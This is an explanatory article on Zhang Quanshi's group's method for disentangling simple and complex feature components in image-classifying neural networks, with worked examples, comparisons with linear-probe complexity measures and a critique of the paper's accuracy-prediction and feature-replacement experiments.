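# Zhang Quanshi's method for separating simple and complex feature components in neural networks

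## How feature complexity is defined and measured

Zhang Quanshi's method for separating simple and complex feature components takes the numbers that one layer of a trained neural network computes for an input, splits them into parts, and ranks each part by how many nonlinear steps a second network needs to reproduce it. Jie Ren, Mingjie Li, Zexu Liu and Quanshi Zhang, all of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, introduced the method in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (2021), where "DNN" is short for deep neural network.

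Ren and co-authors posted a preprint on 29 June 2020 and presented the work as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021. In the preprint's abstract, they report a close relationship between feature complexity and a network's performance, and they kept that sentence in a revision dated December 2023. The conference abstract replaces it with a statement that the analysis helps to improve performance.

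### Layers, features and copying

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Most layers compute weighted sums. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so a chain of these layers alone could do no more than a single one. Designers therefore put nonlinear layers in between, usually ReLU layers, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. This lets the network as a whole apply different weighted sums to different inputs, depending on which numbers the ReLU layers have set to zero. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, whose weighted sums each cover a small patch of the image.

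The feature is the output of a chosen intermediate layer, written f(x) for an input x. Ren and colleagues examine which parts of this single layer's output are simple and which are complex. Elsewhere, "feature" often means a visual pattern, and features are ranked by the layer where they appear. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on image networks, describes edges and simple textures in the first layers and more complex patterns in later ones.

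The method uses knowledge distillation, which trains one network (the student) to copy another (the teacher). Engineers mostly use distillation to shrink large networks. *Feature Decoupled Knowledge Distillation via Spatial Pyramid Pooling* (Gao and Gao, 2022) describes a feature-based form, in which the student trains on the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final answers. Zhang's method also trains a student to copy an intermediate layer, but it does so to measure feature complexity, by examining what a shallow student fails to copy.

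One reason to separate simple components from complex ones is to study generalization, meaning how well a network does on inputs outside its training set. A network over-fits when its loss, a number for how wrong its answers are, is much lower on the training examples than on new ones, and complex components may plausibly account for much of the over-fitting. Another reason is to study adversarial robustness, meaning how well a network keeps its correct answers when someone alters the inputs slightly to mislead it. The 2021 experiments address only generalization. Later papers from Zhang's group address robustness, including *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022), which uses "complexity" for a different quantity, the entropy of the on/off states of a network's ReLU units.

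### What a network could compute and what it does compute

Theorists had studied the complexity of neural networks well before 2020, but they mostly studied its upper limit. For example, Ren and colleagues cite a proof by Maithra Raghu and co-workers that the maximal complexity of a network's features grows exponentially with depth. Such a limit depends only on the architecture, so it doesn't change with training or the task.

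Ren and colleagues distinguish between theoretical complexity, the maximum complexity a network's architecture allows, and real complexity, the amount the trained network uses. They aim to measure real complexity. Their example is a deep network trained on a linear regression problem, where the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The architecture allows much more complex functions, but if training goes well, the network computes roughly that sum and leaves most of its nonlinear capacity unused.

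Ideally the real complexity of a feature would be the smallest number of nonlinear transformations that suffices to compute it. Nobody knows how to count those in a working network, so Ren and colleagues count nonlinear layers instead. This is a coarse unit, since one ReLU layer applies its operation to thousands of numbers at once and still counts as one. The definition then runs as follows. A feature component c has complexity order l if a network with l nonlinear layers can compute it and a network with l − 1 cannot. In symbols, with Φ(l′) standing for a network with l′ nonlinear layers, l is the smallest l′ for which Φ(l′)(x) = c. The whole feature is supposed to be a sum of such components plus a remainder:

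f(x) = c(1)(x) + c(2)(x) + … + c(L)(x) + Δf

where Δf collects everything of an order higher than L.

It is hard to prove that no shallower network can compute a feature component, as that definition requires. An unsigned set of Chinese reading notes, *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNS论文解读*, appears to follow the conference text closely and reports two obstacles that the preprint leaves out. One would have to try every possible architecture, and even with a good one, training is not guaranteed to find the best weights. The conference version therefore presents its procedure as an approximation.

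### Training the disentangler nets

The procedure starts from a trained network, the target network, and one of its layers. For a given depth l, Ren and colleagues build a separate network with exactly l ReLU layers, the disentangler net, and train it on the same images to reproduce the target network's feature. The training loss is the squared distance between the two:

||f(x) − Φ(l)(x)||²

The loss trains the disentangler net only to match the feature's numerical values, not to perform the original task of classifying images. Its output Φ(l)(x) represents the sum of all feature components of order l or lower, c(1)(x) + … + c(l)(x).

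They repeat this with deeper and deeper disentangler nets and subtract neighbouring outputs:

c(l)(x) = Φ(l)(x) − Φ(l−1)(x)

For the shallowest net there is nothing to subtract, so c(1)(x) = Φ(1)(x). What even the deepest net fails to reproduce is Δf.

Each component then gets a size. Its significance is its variance over the input images divided by the variance of the whole feature:

ρ(l) = Var[c(l)(x)] / Var[f(x)]

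A component is a list of numbers, so its variance is the average squared distance between the component for one image and the average component over all images. The Chinese notes use the term "strength" for this quantity. Variance measures how much a component changes from image to image, which may not reflect how much it matters to the network's answer. Ren and colleagues add separate measures for whether other networks share a component (reliability), whether it lowers the training loss (effectiveness) and how much it widens the gap between training and test loss (over-fitting ratio).

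The disentangler nets are residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its own input. A block whose weights are all zero therefore changes nothing, so a deeper net can in principle always match a shallower one of the same width. Each net has m blocks of each of three types, with 128, 256 and 512 channels respectively. A channel is one of the parallel grids of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs. Each block consists of one ReLU layer and one convolutional layer, and two more convolutional layers, one at each end of the net, match the sizes of the input and output. The net has 3m + 1 ReLU layers in total. Ren and colleagues set m to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

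| m | ReLU layers in the disentangler net | Orders that the component covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5–7 |
| 4 | 13 | 8–13 |
| 8 | 25 | 14–25 |
| 16 | 49 | 26–49 |
| 32 | 97 | 50–97 |

Ren and colleagues measured complexity in bands of several orders, because training a net for each of 97 depths would have taken too much computation. The component labelled 7th-order in the preprint is Φ(7) − Φ(4), which covers three orders, and the top band covers 48. A tall bar at "97" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any part of the feature takes 97 layers to compute. The lowest band includes both features that are only a weighted sum, as in the linear regression example, and features that need four ReLU layers, so the method cannot show that a network has learned something linear.

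According to the Chinese notes, Ren and colleagues sped up the training of the six nets by copying the weights of each finished net into the first layers of the next one. This probably makes neighbouring nets more alike than independent training would, which matters because the method subtracts one net's output from the next one's.

### What imperfect training does to the numbers

An invented example with a one-number feature shows how much hangs on the quality of the copies. Take four equally likely inputs, for which the target network's feature is

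f = (3, 1, −1, −3)

Suppose a feature f takes the values (3, 1, −1, −3) on four inputs. Its average is zero and its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Suppose also that a shallow disentangler net can only output one value for the first two inputs and another for the last two, while a deeper net reproduces f exactly. When trained well, the shallow net outputs the average of each pair, (2, 2, −2, −2), which has variance 4. This is the simple component. The complex component is the deeper net's output minus the shallow net's, (1, −1, 1, −1), which has variance 1. Dividing each variance by the variance of f gives the simple component a significance of 4/5 = 0.8 and the complex component a significance of 1/5 = 0.2.

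If the training of the shallow net stops too early, it might instead return (1, 1, −1, −1). The variance of the simple component then falls to 1 and its significance to 0.2. The difference becomes (2, 0, 0, −2), with variance (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 2 and significance 0.4. The feature and the architecture of both nets are unchanged, but stopping the training early has reduced the simple component from four times the size of the complex one to half its size.

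The shares have also stopped adding up to one. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance:

Var[f] = Var[Φ] + Var[f − Φ] + 2 Cov[Φ, f − Φ]

If training can rescale the shallow net's output freely, it stops only when further rescaling no longer lowers the error. At that point the covariance is zero, as in the well-trained case. In the other case, the net has found the right pattern at half the right scale, so the covariance is 1, and twice that accounts for the missing 2 out of 5. A sum well away from one may therefore indicate poor training, but it isn't conclusive, because with six nets in a row, neighbouring components can be correlated even if every net has trained perfectly.

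If a target network has D nonlinear layers, its features have order D at most, so in theory a disentangler net with D layers or fewer should be able to reproduce them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that in practice such a net does not learn everything in the feature, and that it takes D layers or more to come close. They conclude that significance gives "the relative distribution of feature components of different complexity orders" rather than an accurate separation. They claim that the comparison is still fair because they used the same six disentangler nets for every target network.

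That defence holds as long as the disentangler nets under-fit every target equally. If one network's feature is harder to fit for reasons unrelated to depth, the shallow nets will under-fit it more, and it will look more complex.

### Copying random networks

To test whether the measurement responds to complexity, Ren and colleagues needed features whose complexity they could control. They built an untrained network with n ReLU layers and random weights, which output an 8 × 8 × 64 tensor. They then trained a target network to reproduce that tensor, a task they call Task-n, and ran the disentangler nets on what the target network had learned. They did this for n = 0, 2, 8, 26 and 80.

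As expected, target networks that had learned to copy deeper random networks had more of their variance in high-order components. The Chinese notes give details for the two extremes. For Task-0, where the network being copied contains no ReLU layer, the 4th-order component was much larger than any higher-order component. For Task-80, the 7th-order and 13th-order components had grown markedly.

This is good evidence that the measurement ranks tasks correctly, but weaker evidence that its values are accurate, because the growth highlighted in the notes for Task-80 lies in the bands from 5 to 13, far below 80. One reason for the gap is that Ren and colleagues gave every target network the same architecture, with 19 ReLU layers (stated in a footnote). For Task-26 and Task-80, the target network was therefore shallower than the network it had to copy. By their theoretical argument, the target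 network's feature cannot contain components above order 19, so any variance that the 49-layer disentangler net adds to the 25-layer one must come from imperfect fitting.

The test measures difficulty by n, the number of ReLU layers in a random network, but n is only an upper limit on the complexity of the network's output. This is the theoretical complexity that the method was meant to improve on. An 80-layer network with random weights may well compute something that a much shallower one could match. If the outputs of deep random networks are harder to fit, the shallow disentangler nets will under-fit them, which shifts weight towards the complex components, as in the four-input example. The test does not distinguish this under-fitting from a real increase in complexity.

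### Whether order depends on width

A more basic objection is that a feature's order is meaningful only relative to some limit on network width. A standard theorem shows that a network with a single nonlinear layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. Without a limit on width, every feature is therefore of order 1 or indistinguishable from one that is. The definition requires exact equality, which the theorem does not guarantee, but disentangler nets only approximate features, and they do so on a finite set of images that a wide enough single-layer network could fit perfectly.

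The preprint's definition doesn't limit the width of Φ. The conference version seems to have added a limit, since the Chinese notes include a clause fixing the width, followed by the note-taker's question mark in brackets. The doubt is fair, because fixing the width stops everything from collapsing into order 1 but also weakens the link between the definition and the subtraction. Suppose that the component Φ(l) − Φ(l−1) could be computed with only l − 1 layers. Running that computation alongside Φ(l−1) and adding the outputs would give a network with l − 1 layers that does as well as Φ(l), which contradicts the assumption that Φ(l−1) was the best available. The component must therefore need l layers. But this argument requires a network wide enough to hold both computations. If the width is fixed, the argument fails, and a component that the procedure labels as order l could be a simpler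 one that the shallower network was too narrow to include.

Ren and colleagues tested whether the width of the disentangler nets affects the results. They used nets of six widths to analyse one target network, trained for Task-26 on images from CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes). They multiplied the standard channel counts by 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 2, so the narrowest nets had 8, 16 and 32 channels in their three types of block and the widest had 256, 512 and 1,024. The distribution of significance over the orders was similar for all six widths, which they say "proves the trustworthiness" of the method.

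The result is some evidence, but "proves" is too strong. Over a 32-fold range of widths, which covers most of those used in practice, this feature's profile does not depend on the experimenter's arbitrary choice of width. The theorem about very wide networks may not apply at these sizes, since it puts no practical bound on the width it needs, and gradient-based training may not find the weights that it guarantees exist.

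The comparison covers only one target network, though, and that network had learned to imitate random weights, so the result may not hold for features of a real image classifier. The six profiles could also match and still be inaccurate. All six nets are residual networks of the same pattern with the same loss, so if shallow nets of this pattern tend to under-fit, they will tend to do so at every width. Varying the length of training, or using disentangler nets without the residual shortcuts, would test this more directly than varying the number of channels.

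## What the components of trained image classifiers look like and contribute

As well as random networks, Ren and colleagues tested their disentangler nets on image classifiers trained on three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, CUB200-2011 (birds) and Stanford Dogs. For CIFAR-10 they used residual networks, or ResNets, with 8, 14, 20, 32 and 44 layers. For the birds and dogs they used ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, an older design without residual shortcuts.

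Nearly all of these classifiers were trained on small samples. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on between 200 and 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. ResNet-44 classified 28.73% of test images correctly after training on 200 images and 70.66% after training on 5,000, whereas ResNets trained on the full set usually exceed 90%. The best dog classifier reached 37.95%. The results therefore describe networks that had only partly learned their tasks and had probably memorized many of their training images.

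### Heat maps of simple and complex components

To visualize the components, Ren and colleagues took a middle layer of VGG-16 whose output has 512 channels, each a 28 × 28 grid of numbers. They drew one channel as a heat map next to the same channel in each component. The simple components usually showed the general shape of the object, and the complex ones showed details of the shape along with noise.

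This kind of heat map shows where in the photograph a channel is active, but not which visual pattern activated it. "General shape" here therefore means a patch of activity shaped roughly like a bird, which a shallow net might produce from the colour of the plumage against the sky.

The training loss also makes this result more likely. As in the four-input example, a net that cannot predict the fine variation outputs an average, which is smooth. Subtracting a smooth map from a sharper one leaves edges and speckle, so some of the contrast between shape and detail would probably appear for almost any feature, whatever the classifier had learned. Determining whether the speckle is noise requires measuring what each component does, not just looking at it, since two species of bird may differ only in a small marking.

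### Reliability and the amount of training data

Reliability measures how much of a reproduced feature other networks also encode. The idea comes from an earlier finding by Zhang's group that networks trained on the same task from different starting weights learn some similar features. Ren and colleagues compare the target network with two reference networks, A and B, trained on the same task.

They start with a single disentangler net with l ReLU layers, whose output is ψ(x). On top of it they place three convolutional layers, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and each turns ψ(x) into a copy of one network's feature. The loss adds up the three copying errors:

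Σₖ ||fₖ(x) − gₖ(ψ(x))||²

All three copies now come from ψ, but they may contain different information, because g₁ may use a part of ψ that g₂ discards. Ren and colleagues want to keep only what a linear transformation can translate from any copy to any other, so they add three layers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, that map the copies back to ψ. If all three recover ψ, then applying h₁ and then g₂ translates the first network's copy into the second's.

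A second loss, the cycle loss, penalizes whatever the return trips fail to recover:

Σᵣ Σₖ ||hₖ(gₖ(ψᵣ₋₁)) − ψᵣ₋₁||²

Here ψ₀ is the original ψ, and in each of ten rounds, the new ψᵣ is the average of the three return trips from ψᵣ₋₁. To save computation, Ren and colleagues train the g layers first, freeze them, and then train the h layers one round at a time.

Repeating the trip filters out what the networks don't share. In an idealized case, suppose a part of ψ survives only in the first network's copy. One return trip restores that part and the other two return none of it, so the average contains a third of it. After ten rounds, 1/59,049 of it is left. A part that all three copies preserve is fully restored each round.

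The output that survives is the reliable part of the reproduced feature, and reliability is its share of the variance:

Var[Φ(l),reli(x)] / Var[Φ(l)(x)]

The reliability ratio covers all components up to order l, whereas significance covers only one band of orders. A reliability score at 25 layers therefore includes the simple components too.

Ren and colleagues used these measures to compare networks trained on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on more images usually had slightly more of their variance in complex components, but the distribution over the orders barely changed. It was also stable for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on images of birds and dogs, though the largest training sets there were only 2.5 and 4 times the size of the smallest. But reliability was always higher in the CIFAR-10 networks trained on many images than in those trained on few.

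The way a feature's variance divides among the orders stayed stable even though accuracy more than doubled for every depth of ResNet when the number of images rose from 200 to 5,000. This distribution therefore can't explain much of the difference between a poor classifier and a fairly good one of the same depth. The measurement can vary, since it changed when Ren and colleagues changed the task in their random-network test.

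The rise in reliability is harder to interpret because, on CIFAR-10, the score partly measures how closely a network resembles better-trained ones. Both reference networks were ResNet-44s trained on the whole dataset. A target network trained on 5,000 images shares 25 times as much training data with them as one trained on 200, and its classifications are much closer to theirs. This alone should make its feature more similar to theirs. The score would rise in this way even if networks trained on 200 images matched one another perfectly, because it doesn't depend on comparisons between those networks.

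Ren and colleagues chose strong references "in order to obtain convincing results", and using the same pair throughout puts all the targets on one scale. But their conclusion that more data helps a network learn more reliable features also needs a comparison with references trained on as little data as the target. If two networks trained on separate samples of 5,000 images shared more than two trained on separate samples of 200, that would show learning itself had become more stable. The use of strong references also matters for the regression that predicts accuracy from reliable and unreliable components, because similarity to an accurate network is already evidence of accuracy.

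### Contributions to training loss and over-fitting

Other networks may share a component that does nothing for the classification. To measure what each component contributes, Ren and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the feature components. The payoff v(S) of a set S is the negative of the average training loss when the rest of the network receives only the components in S, plus the remainder Δf that no disentangler net reproduced. A component's contribution is

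φ(l) = Σ_S [ |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L! ] × [ v(S ∪ {c(l)}) − v(S) ]

where L is the number of components and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out c(l). The second bracket is the drop in loss when c(l) joins the set. The first is a weight, chosen so that φ(l) equals the average drop over all the orders in which one could add the components. This averaging is needed because a component may help a great deal on its own and very little once another has supplied the same information.

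An invented case with one simple and one complex component has four possible sets:

| What the rest of the network receives | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δf only | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Δf and the simple component | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Δf and the complex component | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Δf and both components | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The simple component lowers the training loss by 1.2 when added first (2.3 − 1.1) and by 1.6 when added second (1.9 − 0.3). Its Shapley value is the average, 1.4. For the complex component, the drops are 0.4 and 0.8, so its Shapley value is 0.6. The two values add up to the whole drop from 2.3 to 0.3.

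Effectiveness is a component's Shapley value divided by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. Suppose the simple component has a Shapley value of 1.4 and a variance of 4, and the complex component has a Shapley value of 0.6 and a variance of 1. Their effectiveness is then 1.4/2 = 0.7 and 0.6/1 = 0.6. The simple component lowers the loss more than twice as much as the complex one but is only slightly more effective by this measure.

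To compute the over-fitting ratio, Ren and colleagues apply the same formula to the gap between test and training loss, then divide each component's share of the gap by its contribution to the training loss. In the example, the simple component's share is 0.45, the average of 0.4 and 0.5, and the complex component's share is 0.35, the average of 0.3 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.45/1.4 ≈ 0.32 for the simple component and 0.35/0.6 ≈ 0.58 for the complex component.

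These ratios have a direct reading. Shapley values add up across payoffs, so a component's contribution to the gap equals its contribution to lowering the training loss minus its contribution to lowering the test loss. It follows that

over-fitting ratio = 1 − (contribution to lowering test loss) / (contribution to lowering training loss)

as long as the component lowers the training loss at all. At 0, the whole improvement carries over to new images. At 1, none of it does, and above 1 the component makes the test loss worse.

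A weakness of both measures is that most of the sets of components did not occur as inputs in training. The classifier's later layers were trained on complete features, so they may produce erratic outputs when given a complex component without the simple ones beneath it. The Shapley value's average includes the network's outputs for such abnormal inputs.

In the shallow networks, ResNet-8 and ResNet-14, simple components were much more effective than complex ones. In the deeper ResNets, components of medium order tended to be the most effective. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that the architecture determines which components are effective. The Chinese reading notes on the conference version appear to give a more specific rule, that the most effective components have an order of about half the network's depth. For ResNet-44 that would be order 22, which falls in the band from 14 to 25.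 This match between order and depth may mean little, because disentangler nets can need more layers than the target network to reproduce the same feature.

Simple components learned from few images were usually more over-fitted than simple components learned from many. Complex components followed no clear rule, which Ren and colleagues suggest might be due to their low effectiveness. This explanation is plausible because when a component barely lowers the training loss, a small measurement error can greatly change its over-fitting ratio. For example, if a component lowers the training loss by 0.02 and widens the gap by 0.03, its ratio is 1.5, but measuring the loss reduction as 0.01 would double the ratio to 3.

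These results do not show that only simple features generalize. The clear result about over-fitting compares simple components only with each other, across training sets of different sizes. Effectiveness refers to the training loss, so a highly effective component could still be useless on new images. In the deeper networks, the simplest components weren't the most effective even on the training images.

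### A measure based on when a feature becomes readable

Researchers have since proposed other measures of complexity, some of which give a whole network one score. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses polynomials to approximate a network's predictions along paths between data points. The effective degree of these polynomials serves as a measure of simplicity that predicts generalization. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) compares a model's gradients across inputs, where the gradients describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. These scores can rank networks, but they don't divide one network's feature into simple and complex parts.

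Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They scored 10,000 individual features of a ResNet50 that they had trained to 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each feature is a direction in the output of the network's penultimate layer. A standard factorization method finds a dictionary of these directions, ten for each class, whose weighted sum approximates the layer's output for any image. A feature's value z is its weight in that sum.

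To score a dictionary feature, they train a linear probe at each layer, a weighted sum of that layer's outputs that tries to predict z. The complexity is

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ I(f_ℓ(x) → z)

where n is the number of layers and I measures how much the probe at layer ℓ can tell about z. For these probes, I equals the variance of z times R², the share of that variance which the probe predicts. If z has variance 1, K is simply one minus the average R².

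Take a network with four layers. If probes predict a colour feature with R² of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the average is about 0.91 and K is about 0.09. If they predict a whisker feature with R² of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the average is 0.35 and K is 0.65. A high K therefore means a complex feature, one that becomes readable late. (One passage in the main text describes the scale the other way round, but the appendix and the results settle the direction.)

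Fel and colleagues grouped the dictionary features into 150 clusters and inspected 30 of them. The simple features responded to colours such as those of sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity responded to poor image quality and to parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for humans. The complex features responded to structured parts such as ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

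Fel and colleagues also measured a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to the score of a class. By the end of training, complex features were generally less important than simple ones, a pattern that was absent after the first pass through the data. Performance still fell noticeably when the researchers progressively removed complex features, starting with the most complex. They propose that many complex features matter little individually but a good deal together. Complex features also varied more than simple ones when random noise was added to the images. This doesn't establish anything about adversarial robustness, because random noise is a much weaker test than changes designed to mislead the network.

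The two sets of pictures can be reconciled, even though general shape is simple for Ren and colleagues and structured shapes are complex for Fel and colleagues. The heat maps show where a channel is active, whereas Fel and colleagues looked at which patterns activate a feature. A rough patch of activity over a bird could therefore come from a late, elaborate computation of its legs.

The results on usefulness agree for shallow ResNets, where simple components were the most effective, but seem to conflict for deep ones. ResNet50 is deeper than any network in the 2021 experiments, and the results of Ren and colleagues suggest that features of medium complexity would matter most in it, yet its simple features did. The different measures may partly explain this. Effectiveness divides a component's contribution by its standard deviation, while the importance score does not, so the importance score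 favors large or frequently active features. In the two-component example, that division reduced the simple component's lead from 1.4 against 0.6 to 0.7 against 0.6. The networks also differed in their training data, with the 2021 networks trained on a few thousand images at most and the others on 1.2 million.

Even on one network, the two measures could rank the same feature differently. A disentangler net starts from the image and can compute the feature in any way its training finds, whereas a linear probe depends on how the target network computes it. If four ReLU layers suffice to compute a feature but the target network assembles it only in its last block, the feature's order is at most 4, while its K is close to 1. The opposite can happen when the target network's early layers compute a feature that a disentangler net of the same depth fails to learn from scratch. Linear probes then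 detect the feature in early layers, but the subtraction assigns it to a higher order.

Fel and colleagues report a sign that K depends on how the network computes a feature. While overall complexity rose early in training and then levelled off, the most important 1% of features became readable at earlier and earlier layers. They interpret this as the network finding shorter computations for the features it relies on most. But they extracted a new dictionary after each pass through the data, so the trend could also arise because features that were simple all along became important. They acknowledge that K overestimates complexity when a layer contains the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. The disentangler nets also overestimate complexity when they under-fit, but by an amount that depends on how well these separate networks train, and there is no reason to expect the two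 methods to overestimate the same features.

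## Whether the components predict or improve accuracy

Ren and colleagues claim in their 2020 preprint that the distribution of a network's feature components is closely connected to the network's performance. They support this with a regression that predicts test accuracy from the sizes of the components. They also report that a classifier becomes more accurate when it receives only the simple components. The experiments don't rule out simpler explanations for either result.

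### Predicting accuracy from eight numbers

The regression uses disentangler nets with 4, 7, 13 and 25 ReLU layers. At each depth, Ren and colleagues split the net's output into a reliable part, which two reference networks share, and an unreliable remainder. From each part they subtract the same part at the next shallower depth, then divide the variance of the difference by the variance of the whole feature. Every network thus gets four reliable shares (r) and four unreliable ones (u). The regression looks for the nine constants that make this formula fit best:

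accuracy ≈ α₁r₄ + α₂r₇ + α₃r₁₃ + α₄r₂₅ + β₁u₄ + β₂u₇ + β₃u₁₃ + β₄u₂₅ + b

A second regression predicts the test loss in the same way.

For CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues used 25 networks, combining five ResNet depths with five training-set sizes. They fitted the regression to 20 networks chosen at random, predicted the other 5, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean error was 2.73 percentage points for accuracy, which ranged from 28.73% to 72.83%, and 0.49 for loss, which ranged from 1.59 to 6.42. They had only 12 networks each for the bird and dog images, so they fitted the regression to 11 and predicted the twelfth. The mean errors in accuracy were 5.66 points for birds and 3.26 for dogs. Ren and colleagues conclude that the connection is strong because these errors are much smaller than the ranges.

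The range is a lenient yardstick, because nearly all of it has one known cause. A network trained on 5,000 images is far more accurate than one trained on 200, whatever its depth. A harder test is to compare the regression with a guess that ignores the features and uses only the number of training images. The guess for each network is the average accuracy of the other networks trained on the same number of images. Ren and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their accuracy table. For the networks trained on 200 images it goes as follows:

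| Network | Accuracy (%) | Average of the other four (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 31.37 | 30.57 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-14 | 31.50 | 30.54 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-20 | 31.56 | 30.52 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-32 | 30.48 | 30.79 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-44 | 28.73 | 31.23 | 2.50 |

The mean error is 1.12 points in this group and 0.65, 0.86, 1.92 and 1.99 points in the groups trained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images. The overall mean is 1.31 points, less than half the regression's error. The same calculation also gives a smaller error than the regression for the birds and dogs. The last column of the next table gives a cruder guess, the average of all the other networks on the same collection, regardless of training-set size.

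| Collection | Regression error | Error when guessing from training-set size | Error when guessing the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.73 | 1.31 | 11.95 |
| Birds | 5.66 | 2.45 | 8.76 |
| Dogs | 3.26 | 2.51 | 8.44 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly favours the guess because the guess always averages four other networks, while a random split would sometimes hold out one or two of them. The effect would be only a few hundredths of a point. The conditions are identical for the birds and dogs.

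The regression predicts accuracy much better than the overall average does, so the eight numbers contain information about accuracy. Training-set size was not an input to the regression, but much of that information was recoverable from the features. However, training-set size accounts for about 99% of the variance in accuracy among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, so almost any quantity that rises or falls steadily with it would predict accuracy well in this sample. To show a connection beyond that, the components would have to account for differences between networks trained on the same images, such as ResNet-32's 72.83% and ResNet-8's 67.80% on 5,000 images. A typical error of 2.73 points is too large for that, since most networks are closer than this to the average for networks trained on the same images.

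The bird and dog regressions are even weaker evidence. Each one fits nine constants to 11 networks, so it can match those networks closely even if the inputs are irrelevant. Repeating the test 1,000 times doesn't help, because there are only 12 ways to leave out one of 12 networks.

### Complexity or reliability

The regression uses both the complexity and the reliability of the components, and reliability probably contributes most to its predictions. The distribution of variance across complexity orders hardly changed with the number of training images, while reliability on CIFAR-10 always rose with it. If the regression succeeds by tracking training-set size, it more likely gets that information from the split between reliable and unreliable shares than from the complexity orders. A high reliable share also partly means that a network resembles the accurate reference networks.

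This is an inference, and the fitted weights could show it to be wrong. More data did shift the features slightly towards complex components, and a regression can give a small but regular shift a large weight. The preprint refers readers to its supplement for the weights, but the supplement gives only the formula. Two further regressions would settle the question, one on the four complexity shares without dividing by reliability and one on the reliability scores alone.

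The conference version may also give the regression less prominence. The Chinese reading notes list four contributions (the decomposition, the pictures of the components, the metrics and the improvement in performance), and predicting accuracy is not among them.

### Predictions for compressed networks

Ren and colleagues also tested the regression on seven networks that they had compressed. They pruned each network by deleting some weights and retraining the rest, then stored the remaining weights with fewer bits. The regression's errors ranged from 0.35 to 6.88 points and averaged 2.66. They describe these errors as relatively small and the test as further support for the connection.

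All seven, however, are compressed versions of networks from the original 25, so their accuracy was largely known in advance. Using each original network's accuracy as the prediction gives an average error of 1.95 points. The regression's largest error was for a ResNet-32 trained on 500 images. It predicted an accuracy of 45.23% for the compressed network, but the actual accuracy was 38.35%, up from 37.94% before compression.

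The test is also only partly independent of the earlier fit. In a separate comparison, Ren and colleagues found that compressing a ResNet-32 changed neither the distribution of its components nor their reliability. If these inputs to the regression stay the same, it must predict about the same accuracy for the compressed network as for the original, so an accurate prediction adds little evidence beyond the earlier fit.

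### Replacing the feature with its simple part

The components can predict accuracy without causing it. Ren and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the feature in the CIFAR-10 ResNets. They fed the output of the disentangler net with seven ReLU layers, Φ(7)(x), into the trained classifier in place of the original feature f(x), and test accuracy rose. They plot the gains for five depths of ResNet and for training sets from 200 images to the full 50,000, on an axis that runs to 5 points, but don't give the numbers in the text.

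The proposed explanation is that Φ(7) keeps the useful simple components and leaves out noisy complex ones. Leaving out the complex ones would help on new images if their over-fitting ratios were above 1, but the preprint found no clear rule for those ratios. In the deeper ResNets, Φ(7) also removes many of the medium-order components that lowered the training loss most effectively. The explanation holds in these networks only if the removed components together do more harm than good on new images, which is possible, but the preprint does not measure it directly.

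The feature replaced in these experiments is the output of the last residual block. In the standard ResNet design for CIFAR-10, only an averaging step and one layer of weighted sums come after that block, so replacing the feature replaces almost the whole classifier. The new classifier is a student network with the teacher's final layer attached, and it differs from the teacher in several ways besides depth. For example, its layers have 128 to 512 channels, compared with 16 to 64 in the standard design. Either the extra width or the different training could explain a gain in accuracy.

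ResNet-8 has seven ReLU layers up to the end of its last block, so by the definition of complexity order, its feature contains no components above order 7. A seven-layer disentangler net therefore has no higher-order components to remove. If accuracy also rose for ResNet-8, something other than removing complexity must have raised it.

Extra data could explain the gain. Training a disentangler net requires images but no labels, since its target is the feature that the classifier computes. The preprint doesn't specify whether the disentangler for a classifier trained on 200 images was trained on only those 200 or also on the other 49,800 CIFAR-10 training images. If it was trained on all of them, it learned the classifier's responses to many images that the classifier had never been trained on. Training a classifier on another network's responses to unlabelled images can by itself improve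 accuracy, so the gain might have nothing to do with simple components.

The networks trained on all 50,000 images are the most informative here, because the training set has no further images to add. A clear gain for these networks would count against the extra-data explanation. Varying the depth of the disentangler net would still be useful, since Ren and colleagues report results only for a seven-layer net. If removing complex components helps, the gain should shrink as deeper nets restore those components. If a disentangler net with 25 or 49 layers improved accuracy just as much, copying would be the better explanation.

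No independent replication of the replacement experiment or the regression seems to have appeared, though another group could run both with standard networks and a public dataset. Later work on feature complexity has tended to start from other definitions. For example, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* uses a definition based on linear probes.

### Pruned and distilled networks

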